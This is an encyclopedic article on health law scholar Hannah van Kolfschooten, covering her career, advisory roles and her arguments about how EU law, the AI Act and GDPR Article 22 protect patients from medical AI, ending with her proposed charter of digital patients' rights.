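# Hannah van Kolfschooten: career and work on health AI, EU law and patients' rights

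## Education, posts and advisory roles

Hannah van Kolfschooten is a Dutch-trained health law scholar who studies how European Union law governs artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine. She received her doctorate from the University of Amsterdam in March 2025 and is now a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Basel in Switzerland. She is known for arguing, in law reviews, medical journals and newspapers since 2021, that the EU regulates medical AI mainly as a product and gives few rights to the patients it is used on. Patients' rights are the rights people have when seeking or receiving healthcare, such as informed consent, medical confidentiality and access to care. She also advises the European office of the World Health Organization (WHO) and sits on a forum that advises the European Commission on its AI legislation.

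### Amsterdam and the pandemic

Van Kolfschooten earned two master's degrees cum laude at Amsterdam, one in health law in 2018 and one in information law in 2019. She also spent a semester at Stellenbosch in South Africa, according to her University of Amsterdam profile. From 2019 to 2025 she was a lecturer and researcher in the university's health law group, where she taught and coordinated the master's course on international and European health law while writing her thesis.

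The earliest publications on the University of Basel's list of her work, from 2019, are about epidemics, not AI. In the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* she examined what EU coordination of serious cross-border health threats implied for informed consent in national pandemic policies. A Dutch article of the same year was about the conflict between contact tracing (finding the people whom an infected person has met) and privacy. She soon applied this work to COVID-19. On 28 January 2020, a month before the Netherlands confirmed its first case, she and her colleague Anniek de Ruijter published a newspaper piece urging attention to rights in the response to the virus. Later that year they wrote a longer legal analysis of contact tracing and privacy in the EU for *Contemporary Security Policy*.

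Contact-tracing apps raise similar issues to medical AI because they process health data about people who may have had little say in their introduction. Van Kolfschooten's 2019 article on consent had already examined how EU action can put pressure on a right protected by national law, a pattern that recurs in her later work. In 2020 she also wrote a commentary on the Dutch court ruling about SyRI, a government system that linked personal data to detect welfare fraud. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. By the end of July she had published a comment in *BMJ Opinion* on how little the proposal dealt with health, and in 2022 she published an article on patients' rights in the *Common Market Law Review*.

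Van Kolfschooten told *The Parliament Magazine* that her interest in the subject began when she learned how AI tools exclude certain groups, and gave the example of skin cancer tools that often fail on Black skin (University of Amsterdam, *Hannah van Kolfschooten interviewed by Parliament Magazine on Hi-tech health*, 2023). Her publication list partly supports this account. In November 2020, she, de Ruijter and Katrina Perehudoff warned that a pandemic policy aimed only at saving as many lives as possible could deepen social inequality. But most of her early titles concern privacy and consent, and her first full article on bias in medical AI dates from 2023.

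Van Kolfschooten made three research stays in the last years of her doctorate. The longest was at Harvard Law School, from January to July 2023, funded by three Dutch foundations. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2023), she described a programme of about 15 legal researchers who met weekly to present their work. She was also a guest of the law school's Petrie-Flom Center, which specialises in health law and bioethics. She said that seeing how differently regulation works in the United States gave her a lot of inspiration. The stay also led her to write about women's health rights in climate litigation with another visiting researcher. She then spent a summer in Verona and most of April 2024 at the Fondation Brocher, a Swiss foundation that hosts visiting researchers.

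### The doctorate

Van Kolfschooten defended her dissertation in the University of Amsterdam's Agnietenkapel on 6 March 2025. Her supervisors were Johan Legemaate and Anniek de Ruijter, with Kristina Irion of the university's Institute for Information Law as co-supervisor. The 382-page thesis, *Patients' rights protection and artificial intelligence in the European Union* (2025), examines whether the EU's current legal frameworks adequately protect patients' rights as algorithms spread through healthcare, and proposes alternatives. According to the university's report of the defence, she concluded that the hype around AI has pushed the patient out of the centre of attention and that there is still little legislation aimed specifically at patients' rights. She called for a European charter to fill the gap.

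In *AI in healthcare* (2025), an interview the University of Amsterdam published around the time of her defence, Van Kolfschooten gave the example of a home care company that bought every employee an iPad because the device suited its new image. Neither the employees nor the patients understood the new way of working, and they lost time over it. She said management often imposes AI from above in the same way, although trust between doctor and patient depends heavily on autonomy. The anecdote is thin evidence about AI, but it shows that she objects more to how institutions introduce technology than to the technology itself.

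The thesis is largely a collection of articles. In *EU regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health*, her research plan for the Brocher stay, van Kolfschooten proposed seven published papers between an introduction and a conclusion. Their topics included medical devices regulation, automated decisions under data protection law, the AI Act, "femtech" (technology for women's health) and public health surveillance, the last of which would have brought her pandemic work into the thesis. Her main question was how the EU can regulate algorithmic decision-making in health while sufficiently safeguarding patients' rights, particularly the rights to privacy, information and informed consent. She planned to begin with a normative stage, working out what "patients' rights" mean in an EU context and by what criteria to judge whether the law protects them. She would then examine existing EU law and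 the constitutional limits on what the EU can do about health, and finally test the results on case studies.

The finished book has ten chapters. An embargo until 6 March 2027 keeps the complete text offline, along with the separate versions of the introduction, chapters 2 and 3, and the conclusions. Chapter 2 deals with patients' rights in the human rights-based approach to health, and chapter 3 with a common framework for protecting them across Europe. Their titles suggest that these chapters set out the standards against which she measures EU law. A printed edition exists, but anyone working online has to reconstruct those standards and her overall conclusions from her articles. This is workable because she published steadily on the same questions, but the articles address different audiences, and the earlier ones discuss drafts of laws that have since changed.

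### The move to Basel

At Basel, she belongs to the chair of Nils Schaks, professor of public law with a focus on life sciences law, and to the Centre for Life Sciences Law, which he co-directs. The University of Basel's *Hannah van Kolfschooten* dates her time at Amsterdam to 2019–2025 but gives no starting date for her Basel post. SpeakerHub's *Dr. Hannah van Kolfschooten*, in a directory of public speakers, places her at both universities at once, while the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hannah van Kolfschooten* lists only Amsterdam.

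Van Kolfschooten probably went from visitor to staff member at the Basel centre in the last quarter of 2025. On 29 September the centre still called her "our visiting researcher", in an item now in the University of Basel's *News archive*, and on 22 October she gave a guest lecture there on AI in public health interventions. *Artificial intelligence, intellectual property, and human rights* (van Kessel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, came out on 25 November with her Amsterdam affiliation, but this is weak evidence because authors usually settle their affiliations months before publication. By 12 December she was presenting herself as a researcher at the Basel centre in *Health AI Governance & Legal-Ethical Advisor* (2025), an entry on the business networking site b2match. She may instead have joined the staff at the turn of the year, since a visitor could also have written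 that entry.

Switzerland is outside the EU, but she still writes about EU policy. In 2026, in *The Lancet Regional Health – Europe*, she and three co-authors criticised the EU's Safe Hearts Plan, a strategy against cardiovascular disease that relies heavily on AI. In an interview with Vahlensieck (2026), *AI in cardiology*, she described a "benefit gap". A model may correctly identify people at high risk of heart disease before they have symptoms, but this improves their health only if clinicians know what to do with the prediction and the health system has a process for treating them. She therefore considers a comprehensive rollout premature, though she acknowledges that the research results are promising.

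She has also examined whether doctors could use AI in decisions on euthanasia requests, and has written with Angela Hefti and Aminta Ossom about climate cases before the European Court of Human Rights. Her other subjects include cancer survivors' "right to be forgotten", compulsory contraception, and the legal tools Dutch cities can use to promote healthier food.

### Advisory roles

Since September 2025, van Kolfschooten has been a member of the Technical Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health, which advises WHO's Regional Director for Europe, whose region covers 53 countries, many of them outside the EU. WHO/Europe (2025) lists ten members, including van Kolfschooten, chosen from 330 applicants. The University of Amsterdam's *Hannah van Kolfschooten joins WHO's new expert group on AI for health* (2025) incorrectly gives the number as seven. The group launched in Porto on 24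 September 2025 for an initial two years, and WHO expects it to meet at least once a year. Its members advise on how to build ethics, oversight and regulation into AI strategies, and on how health services should monitor and evaluate the AI systems they adopt. Van Kolfschooten works on the legal and ethical side, particularly patients' rights, as she told ICT&health's *US medical AI tools can't simply be transplanted to Europe* (2026).

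The second body, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, is much larger and closer to lawmaking. Article 67 of the Act provides for this forum of outside experts and interest groups, and the European Commission appointed its members on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). According to the Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*, the 174 members were chosen from more than 700 applicants. They serve two-year terms, renewable once. The University of Basel reported that month that van Kolfschooten was among them. She represents Health Action International, a non-profit organisation for which she works as a consultant.

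The forum writes opinions and recommendations at the request of the Commission or the board of member states' representatives that oversees the Act. It has no decision-making power, and one member among 174 cannot expect to determine its advice. The Commission must consult the forum, among others, when preparing requests for new technical standards and when drafting common specifications (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). The standards turn the Act's general duties into requirements that an engineer can check. In a 2024 lecture on how to protect patients' rights, *The EU regulatory framework on medical AI tools*, van Kolfschooten put the standardisation process first among the tasks at hand.

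The forum started late, however. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, complains in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* that the selection ended nine months after applications closed. As a result, it says, important work in the first half of 2026, including guidelines on high-risk systems, went ahead without organised outside input. The forum first met on 19 June.

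She does both paid and unpaid advisory work. In a short biography for a Basel innovation conference, b2match's *Hannah van Kolfschooten*, she lists governments, campaigning organisations and health technology companies among those she works with. Her work with them includes helping to implement the AI Act and the medical device rules. Before the WHO appointment, she also co-chaired a European Commission network on AI and health inequalities.

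### The laws behind the work

Several EU laws can apply to a single piece of medical software. One is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which covers AI in all sectors and sets stricter duties for riskier systems. Van Kolfschooten's 2024 lecture lists AI medical devices, software that prices health insurance and software that classifies emergency calls as high-risk; medical chatbots and sensors in elderly care as low-risk; and hospital administration as minimal-risk. High-risk systems must meet the strictest requirements short of a ban, including risk management, data governance and human oversight. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, and some on the deployer, such as the hospital that uses it. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

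Two older regulations govern the safety and performance of medical devices (the MDR) and in vitro diagnostic devices such as blood tests (the IVDR). They cover software if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A chatbot that people ask about their symptoms can therefore fall outside these regulations if the company offers it as a source of general information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data and gives health data extra protection. Its Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

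None of these is a law on patients' rights. The EU treaties leave the organisation and delivery of medical care to the member states, and the EU regulates medical AI mostly through its power over the internal market in goods and services. Patients' rights such as consent and confidentiality remain largely national matters. Van Kolfschooten's *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (2024) finds that every member state protects a core of patient autonomy, medical data protection and physical integrity, with some variation, but that national health laws are not necessarily adapted to algorithms. Her criticism of EU law starts from the fact that rules for AI come mainly from the EU, while rules for patients come mainly from the member states.

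## Her case that EU law leaves patients exposed to health AI

Van Kolfschooten first made the argument at length in *EU Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a *Common Market Law Review* article about the Commission's draft AI Act. She wrote that the EU was promoting AI in healthcare through its digital single market, but that it was unclear whether the EU could also provide the protection of patients' rights that should come with this. In *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights* (2024), she went further, arguing that the existing rules are insufficient and that the EU should fill the gap itself.

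### Approved products, missing rights

The argument starts from the EU's power over the market. In the *Tobacco Advertising* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU may not use its other treaty powers for the sole purpose of protecting health. It can, however, regulate goods and protect health as a side effect, as it does in the AI Act. Because the Act harmonises the rules for AI systems, a member state generally cannot refuse a product that meets them or add requirements that would obstruct its sale. The EU therefore largely decides which AI tools, and which risks, patients may encounter.

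The conditions for entering the market are mostly duties for companies, and patients have no role in meeting them. A manufacturer must test and document its device, and for all but the lowest-risk devices a private certifier, called a notified body, checks the result. In a footnote, van Kolfschooten counts one individual right in the AI Act, Article 85, which she calls merely procedural and inapplicable to AI medical devices. She appears to have conflated two provisions. Article 85 of the Act as adopted in 2024 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation of certain decisions, is the one that excludes medical devices. It covers a separate list of high-risk uses, including emergency triage and the pricing of health insurance. Patients therefore have slightly more rights than she says, but someone whose scan an AI device misreads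 still has no right to an explanation under the Act.

Patients' rights remain mostly national and uneven. Van Kolfschooten counts fourteen core rights that every member state recognises, but it is often uncertain how they apply to AI. *Mapping the regulatory landscape for artificial intelligence in health*, a study of ten European countries, gives the example of Sweden, where the law entitles patients to information about a proposed treatment, but it is unclear how far this applies when the treatment involves an AI device. In her 2025 interview with the University of Amsterdam, van Kolfschooten warned that patients who cross a border may find themselves in a country that shares their medical records with companies.

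She therefore concludes that the EU, having allowed these risks, should also give patients rights that address them. She points to the EU's treaty duty to ensure a high level of health protection in all its policies, though she accepts that this duty is hard to enforce in court. This conclusion is the part of her argument most open to dispute. Harmonised product rules do not stop a member state from requiring doctors to explain a treatment and obtain consent, whatever software they use, and national parliaments could update their own patient laws. She replies that protection would still vary between countries, while the products circulate throughout the EU on the same terms.

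Van Kolfschooten explains in *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* (2023) that the EU's equality legislation on access to healthcare covers only sex, race and ethnicity, not age. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids age discrimination, but the Commission's 2008 proposal for detailed rules outside employment had not become law when she wrote. An older patient could therefore receive poor care from an EU-approved device and have no specific EU equality law to invoke.

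Other legal scholars have reached similar conclusions. Ebers (2024), in *AI Robotics in Healthcare*, describes gaps and inconsistencies in how medical device law and the AI Act protect patients. Solaiman and Malik (2024), in *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union*, argue that the Act could shift power from patients and doctors to private companies, and that liability law helps only after harm has occurred. Solaiman has since written with van Kolfschooten, so his later agreement with her is less independent.

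### The Council of Europe's convention

A human rights treaty seemed to offer patients protection that EU law did not. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was drafting one on AI that non-European states could also join. In *The Council of Europe's Artificial Intelligence Convention* (2023), van Kolfschooten welcomed the draft because it promised enforceable rights to non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and redress. It would also have required a human rights assessment of every AI system before deployment.

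She and Carmel Shachar gave a more mixed assessment later that year in *The Council of Europe's AI Convention (2023-2024)* (2023). They praised the draft convention's international reach, its coverage of the whole life of an AI system and the prospect of enforcement through the European Court of Human Rights. But they criticised it for treating all sectors alike, as the AI Act does, and for barely considering whether AI calls for new human rights. They also saw problems with its definitions and the global negotiations, and urged the Council to keep the draft's wide scope and focus on rights.

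Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reviewed the available negotiation documents and found that the level of protection had fallen before the Council adopted the convention in May 2024. In *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024), a guest article for EDRi, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law objects that the final text omits the preservation of health. Audrey Lebret is less critical, arguing in an article listed by Obvia, a Canadian research observatory, that the convention gives patients new procedural safeguards but does not adapt their rights to the digital context.

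Van Kolfschooten's later criticism overstates how far the convention excludes healthcare. In the 2024 charter paper she writes that the convention for now applies only to the public sector and so generally excludes healthcare in most EU countries. She concedes in a footnote that, under the EU court's broad reading of "public", it might cover most health services. The convention also requires states to address the risks from private actors, although it lets them choose how. Its main weakness for patients is how much it leaves to each state.

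### Five groups of rights and one prediction

Van Kolfschooten sorts the core rights into five groups: access to healthcare, privacy and confidentiality, information, autonomy, and effective remedy. One tool in her 2024 lecture shows how a single system can affect all five. UMC Utrecht, a Dutch university hospital, developed it to predict which preterm babies will have an intellectual disability, so that doctors can draw up a care plan early. The training data are brain recordings (EEGs) from the first three days of life of 369 babies and data on their development at ages two to three and five to seven. The tool makes a prediction from a new baby's EEG, and a slide in the lecture gives the hypothetical example of a 95% chance of severe intellectual disability at age five.

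The slides do not match the tool's features to the rights, but her account of each right in the charter paper can be used to do so. The size of the dataset is relevant to access to healthcare because a group of 369 babies may include very few from some minorities or with rare conditions, and the tool could then miss children who need support. The slides do not give the group's composition, so this risk still needs to be checked.

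The data raise a privacy problem because they link a newborn's brain activity to years of later development. The child cannot consent to this, and the GDPR does not always require consent for processing health data. Removing names may not solve the problem because, as van Kolfschooten notes, truly anonymising health data is not always possible. The prediction is also new sensitive information, which could stay linked to the child for years.

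The right to information requires more than giving parents a percentage. If the doctor cannot explain what in the EEG led to the result, the parents can hardly judge it. Even a perfectly calibrated 95% prediction would be wrong for one in twenty babies who received it, and nobody could tell at the time which ones. Patients also have a right not to know about their health, but a newborn cannot exercise it.

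Parents' autonomy depends on whether they can refuse the prediction and still get good care for their baby. Van Kolfschooten doubts that patients generally have this choice with AI. She told the University of Amsterdam that the Utrecht tool is somewhat controversial because people may start treating children differently. A family might lower its expectations of a child and so help bring about the outcome the tool predicted.

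An effective remedy is hard to get because the error may take five years to appear. By then, the family would have to show that the prediction caused the harm, rather than the premature birth or a later event. They might also need access to the training data to show that it included too few babies like theirs.

Some of these difficulties existed before AI, since a doctor's prognosis from a brain scan can also be wrong, unwelcome and hard to challenge. AI adds others because it is opaque, needs large amounts of data and can repeat one error wherever hospitals use the same software. It may also support the same rights, and van Kolfschooten acknowledges that it can speed up decisions, make remote care possible and tailor treatment to the person.

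### The AI cycle of health inequity

Van Kolfschooten argues that bias can enter health AI when developers collect the data, when they build the model and when people use it. The resulting inequality then feeds back into the data. She calls this the "AI cycle of health inequity", and her 2023 paper applies it to older patients. Product rules treat bias as a defect in the device, which she argues misses much of the problem.

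Data can be outdated or omit some people. Van Kolfschooten gives the example of an algorithm trained on Eurostat figures from 2015, when 24.5% of people aged 65 to 74 had recently looked for health information online. By 2022 the share was 36.16%, so the algorithm would underestimate how many people in this age group do so. Clinical trials often exclude older adults. When building a model, developers may use age to guess whether a patient would want surgery, or fit one model to groups in whom the same disease looks different.

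Even a sound model can harm patients through the way it is used. A hospital may require patients to enter their data online, but in the 2022 figures she cites, 35.55% of people aged 65 to 74 had never used the internet, compared with 10.37% of everyone over 16. A doctor may assume that an older patient will not understand a digital tool and so not offer it. Older people then benefit less from the technology, which reinforces the stereotype and leaves them underrepresented in the next dataset.

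Her evidence is strongest for the prejudice at the start of the cycle. Several studies found that health professionals were less likely to recommend breast cancer surgery, the standard treatment, to older patients than to otherwise identical younger ones. A Yale review of 422 studies, covering 7 million people in 45 countries, found a strong association between ageism and a wide range of health outcomes. But those studies date from 1969 to 2017 and are about ageism in general, so they cannot show that AI makes it worse. AI might even help, because a model that ignored age would make the same recommendation about surgery for patients who differed only in age.

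More recent evidence supports another part of the cycle, unequal performance. Van Kolfschooten told ICT&health in 2026 that some breast screening algorithms work less well for women from minority backgrounds or with dense breast tissue, leading to different rates of false alarms. Dense tissue also makes mammograms harder for radiologists to read, so not every such difference comes from social inequality. To confirm the whole cycle, researchers would have to follow a tool for years and show that its biased results changed patients' care and then the data used to train later tools. None of the evidence she describes does this, so the existence and size of the full cycle remain unproven, though it is a useful checklist of where bias can arise.

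The legal criticism does not depend on the complete loop. Device law requires manufacturers to specify a target population, but distinguishes only broadly between adults, children and infants, so a device can pass without separate results for older adults. The draft AI Act added requirements for representative data, but a company could still satisfy them by defining the intended use very narrowly. Van Kolfschooten imagines software for deciding which COVID-19 patients need a breathing tube, intended only for white men aged 45 to 65 in well-resourced hospitals. It could comply with the data rules while leaving everyone else without the tool. Neither device law nor the draft Act dealt with doctors who do not offer a device because of a patient's age. The 2024 Act partly addresses this by requiring providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understand AI.

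### Chatbots and "shadow health systems"

All these product safeguards apply only if the product counts as a medical device. Many health apps and chatbots do not, because their makers declare no medical purpose. Two tools can do much the same thing and face different rules because one company describes its tool as diagnostic and the other calls it informational. The second company usually avoids the AI Act's high-risk duties as well. A disclaimer does not guarantee an exemption, since the intended purpose also depends on promotional material, but careful wording makes the rules much easier to avoid.

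In *Emerging shadow health systems* (2026), Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik argue that this gap has become a public health problem. Their main example is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in the United States in January 2026 but had not yet made available in the EU, Britain or Switzerland when they wrote. It uses the same underlying model as ordinary ChatGPT, but users can connect their medical records and health apps to it. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week already ask ChatGPT about health. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik use "shadow health systems" to mean private infrastructures that perform some functions of a health system, such as being the first point of contact for a worried person, without its legal safeguards.

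They expect four effects. Chatbots may change who sees a doctor and when, because overly cautious advice would send people with minor symptoms to crowded clinics and false reassurance would delay care for serious illness. Patients may come to trust a confident, personalised answer over their doctor's. Responsibility for medical decisions may move from professionals to people without the training to make them. And a two-tier system may develop, in which wealthier patients use a chatbot before seeing a doctor and others use a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor.

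The paper is a conceptual analysis, and Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik say that measuring the real effects will be essential. The first prediction particularly needs data, because it allows for both more and fewer visits to the doctor. How to judge the two-tier system depends largely on what chatbots are compared with, since a chatbot may be worse than a doctor but still better than nothing for someone who cannot get an appointment. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik grant that the tools can lower barriers to information and offer early guidance, but they point out that people without a doctor are also the least likely to discover a chatbot's mistake.

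Other EU laws still apply, but van Kolfschooten and Petročnik consider them ill-suited to the task. Consumer law prohibits misleading claims but mainly protects people's economic interests. It does not require a company to show in advance that its health advice is clinically sound. The GDPR relies heavily on individual consent, but moving medical records into private systems affects more than the person who clicks "agree".

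They propose tighter rules rather than a ban. The Commission would presume a medical purpose when software processes clinical-grade health data and gives personalised guidance, unless the company can show otherwise. Alternatively, the EU could add certain health chatbots to the AI Act's high-risk list, whether or not they are medical devices. They also propose strict limits on reusing the data for AI training or advertising, and ways to return some of its economic value to public health systems.

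Van Kolfschooten thinks safeguards for chatbots should follow from the role they play. In August 2026, ICT&health put it to her that people have always consulted books, websites and search engines about their health, and nobody required clinical trials of those. She replied that a book or website provides static information, whereas a chatbot holds a personal conversation, interprets symptoms and may take the place of a professional.

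The reply is convincing for a service that reads someone's medical records and advises them over months. It is less convincing for a single general question, where a chatbot's answer may differ little from a good web page. Search engines have also become more like chatbots, and van Kolfschooten co-wrote a piece in 2025 on the risks of Google's AI summaries. The proposed presumption largely avoids this problem because it requires both clinical-grade data and personalised guidance, but it would therefore not cover the many people among the 230 million weekly users who only type in a question.

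### Hype, prestige and the cost of going without

Van Kolfschooten thinks hospitals often adopt AI for the wrong reasons. In 2025 she told the University of Amsterdam that they spend heavily on it because they think it is "cool", and that developers' views count for too much and patients' for too little. "AI should improve patient care, not just enhance a hospital's reputation," she said. She rejected the idea that healthcare must choose between AI and letting people die, and said that spending the same money on staff and salaries could address many of healthcare's problems.

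She gave no figures for that comparison, which is hard to make because some of the money comes from private investors and a government cannot simply redirect it into nurses' pay. Private investors put about €655 million into healthcare AI in 2022, according to figures cited in her charter paper. Her point is stronger for hospitals' own budgets, where money spent on licences for unproven software could otherwise pay for staff.

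Supporters of medical AI answer that not using it also harms patients. *The underuse of AI in the health sector* treats missed benefits as an opportunity cost, to be weighed alongside the risks of misuse. Molbæk-Steensig and Scheinin (2025), in *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare-Related Settings*, see promise in using AI to fulfil the right to health through better diagnosis, treatment and use of resources, but also recognise risks to privacy and dignity. On this view, patients also have a complaint if an available tool would have caught their cancer but was not used. Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, expects healthcare AI to have more advantages than disadvantages, but agrees with van Kolfschooten that existing rules largely ignore the patient.

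Her more recent comments are compatible with this answer. She told ICT&health that AI has already improved workflows and diagnosis in many radiology settings, and that the EU should encourage tools proven to improve patients' outcomes. When the interviewer noted that many clinicians use AI tools despite hospital bans, she said this may point to a clinical need and suggested guidelines or safe alternatives. The interviewer also raised OpenEvidence, a clinical decision tool that 65% of American physicians reportedly use and that its maker withdrew from Europe, citing the AI Act. Van Kolfschooten replied that one departure does not show that Europe is hostile to clinical AI, and that European alternatives suited to local guidelines and health systems are emerging. She did not say whether they are as good as OpenEvidence.

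## The rights she proposes for patients

Van Kolfschooten has tried to give patients the rights she finds missing from EU law, first by reading an existing data protection rule in their favour and then by writing a new European charter. In *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (2024), she asked whether Article 22 of the GDPR already lets patients refuse automated medical decisions. National health laws do not directly give them this right. A patient can refuse an operation by a robot because the law protects her physical integrity, but refusing does not entitle her to a human surgeon instead.

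The GDPR has practical advantages for patients. It is the same throughout the EU, independent authorities enforce it, and hospitals have data protection officers whom patients can contact. It also obliges organisations to design their systems so that people can exercise their rights. Van Kolfschooten imagines an AI insulin system that records the reason for a dose, such as a meal or exercise, and lets the patient ask for more information.

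### Three conditions and a credit score

Article 22 applies only to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it uses health data, there must also be explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

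The Court of Justice of the EU first interpreted these conditions in a case about loans, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay. Banks used the agency's scores but made the lending decisions themselves, so on a narrow reading of Article 22, the score was only preparation for the decision and the article did not apply to the agency.

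The Court rejected this reading because a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". It feared that companies could otherwise circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them, according to a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. A score now counts as a decision if the lender draws "strongly" on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) noted, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, so the argument was about whether they were decisions.

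Scholars had also disagreed about whether Article 22 forbids such decisions by default or only allows people to object to them. In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Mike (2026) reads SCHUFA as settling this in favour of a prohibition with exceptions. The difference matters for patients because a sick person may not know that software made a decision, let alone object to it. Under a prohibition, the hospital has to show that an exception applies.

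### The skin-cancer tool

Van Kolfschooten applies the conditions to software that classifies a photograph of a skin lesion as benign or malignant. A doctor looks at the photograph and the classification, then makes the diagnosis. After SCHUFA, the classification may well count as a decision. It also has significant effects, whether right or wrong, because the patient's treatment depends on it. The "solely" condition is the hard one to meet, because the doctor is free to ignore the software.

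According to the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful, which requires a competent person who can change the result. Van Kolfschooten doubts that doctors always meet this standard because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's result over one's own judgement. In one study she cites, doctors used a computer aid to decide which mammograms needed further examination. When the computer missed an abnormality, a significant number of them also failed to act on it. With ambiguous images, they took the lack of a warning as a reason not to call the patient back. A more recent study found automation bias among radiologists at every level of experience. Both studies are about breast screening, though it is reasonable to infer that automation bias also affects skin cancer diagnosis.

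A doctor who usually agrees with the software may still add something, since two good readers of the same photograph will usually agree. The share of the software's errors that the doctor corrects would be more informative. The type of error also matters. Doctors normally confirm a suspected skin cancer with a biopsy, so they have a chance to catch a wrong "malignant" result, but a patient with a wrong "benign" result may simply be sent home. Article 22 is therefore most useful where software screens out patients whom no doctor then examines. Van Kolfschooten describes semi-automated diagnosis of this kind, in which the doctor sees the original image only in borderline cases.

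She thinks that SCHUFA does not necessarily clarify "solely", but that the Court could interpret the word as broadly as it interpreted "decision". A stronger argument for her position is that if the classification is itself the decision, the software reaches it with no human involvement, and what the doctor does afterwards is relevant only to how much the classification affects the patient. But SCHUFA was about a score that one company passed to another. A hospital that runs the software on its own patients both produces the result and acts on it, so the Court's worry about companies dividing the work applies much less. Van Kolfschooten expects the answer to depend on the individual case.

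Mike also favours a broad reading. Mike concludes from decisions by national courts and data protection authorities that human review fails if the reviewer has no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it. These decisions are mostly about gig work, banking and public administration, where reviewers may lack both, whereas a dermatologist usually has such criteria and authority. On this test, most tools that only advise a doctor would probably remain outside Article 22, unless a hospital's workload or rules made the doctor's review a formality.

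### Consent, oversight and the "health-conformant" reading

Even if Article 22 applies, van Kolfschooten doubts that its safeguards help patients much. When a decision relies on consent or a contract, the patient can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the result. But human intervention may be a weak remedy, because the doctor who reviews the decision may have the same automation bias that helps to bring the tool under Article 22. Van Kolfschooten cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians had great difficulty recognising systematically biased AI models, even with image-based explanations. Doctors who rely on AI for years may also lose the skill to overrule it, or may fear a lawsuit for overruling it.

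Human intervention may also come too late, because the right applies to the final decision. By then, a surgical robot may have injured the patient or a wrong result may have delayed treatment. The right does not let a patient choose a human decision from the start. However, Van Kolfschooten accepts that training and realistic testing can reduce automation bias, and thinks that doctors with adequate AI skills can protect patients when they use diagnostic tools.

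Van Kolfschooten objects to consent because the word means different things in health law and data protection law. In health law, a doctor must explain the risks and alternatives in a way that suits the particular patient, who can then choose another treatment. Under the GDPR, consent is one of several legal grounds for using data, and the organisation does not have to offer another treatment. Someone who needs care and has no alternative is hardly free to refuse. She adds that precision medicine tools can use thousands of variables, which makes it very hard for patients to understand what they are agreeing to.

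She proposes a "health-conformant reading" of Article 22, interpreting it in light of the ethical values behind patients' rights in the member states. This reading would allow automated medical decisions but attach conditions to them. She hopes it will eventually lead to a separate EU right for patients.

The article says little about what a court should do differently. The reading would presumably require a hospital seeking consent to explain the alternatives to AI as it explains the alternatives to surgery. It might also require the doctor overseeing the AI to step in while other treatments are still possible. But a court cannot easily disregard the word "solely" when interpreting the law, and van Kolfschooten concedes that her solution may be more useful in theory than in practice. Patients often cannot find out that a decision was automated, and objecting does not guarantee a different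 result.

### The right to an explanation

Since her article, the Court has strengthened a related right. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, it ruled on what Article 15 of the GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used. It cannot withhold details simply by invoking trade secrets; a court or supervisory authority must weigh the interests on both sides.

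This addresses part of van Kolfschooten's complaint that judges had not clarified the right to an explanation, but it may not help the patient with the skin lesion. Mike cites research by Metikoš and Ausloos showing that national courts disagree about whether this duty applies only to decisions covered by Article 22. If it does, the doctor's involvement could deprive the patient of the explanation as well as the right to refuse.

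Article 86 of the AI Act would suit her case better because it does not contain the word "solely". It entitles people to an explanation of an AI system's role when a deployer uses its output to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. But it applies only to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and AI medical devices generally count as high-risk under the product laws in Annex I instead. A patient can therefore demand an explanation from an insurer that used AI to price her health insurance, but not from a hospital that used AI to examine her skin.

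### Nineteen rights in one charter

The charter, which van Kolfschooten published in *Digital Society* in April 2025, would directly give patients the right to refuse. It sorts fourteen existing rights and five new ones into the same five groups she uses to analyse the risks of AI.

| Group | Existing rights | New rights |
|---|---|---|
| Access to healthcare | Available, accessible, acceptable and good-quality care; non-discrimination | Access to new healthcare technologies |
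| Privacy and confidentiality | Privacy; medical confidentiality; medical data protection | Mental privacy |
| Information | Information on one's health; information on treatment options; the right not to know | Digital health literacy |
| Autonomy | Informed consent; physical integrity; mental integrity | Meaningful human contact; freedom from automated medical decision-making |
| Effective remedy | Information after treatment; access to complaint systems; compensation for harm | None |

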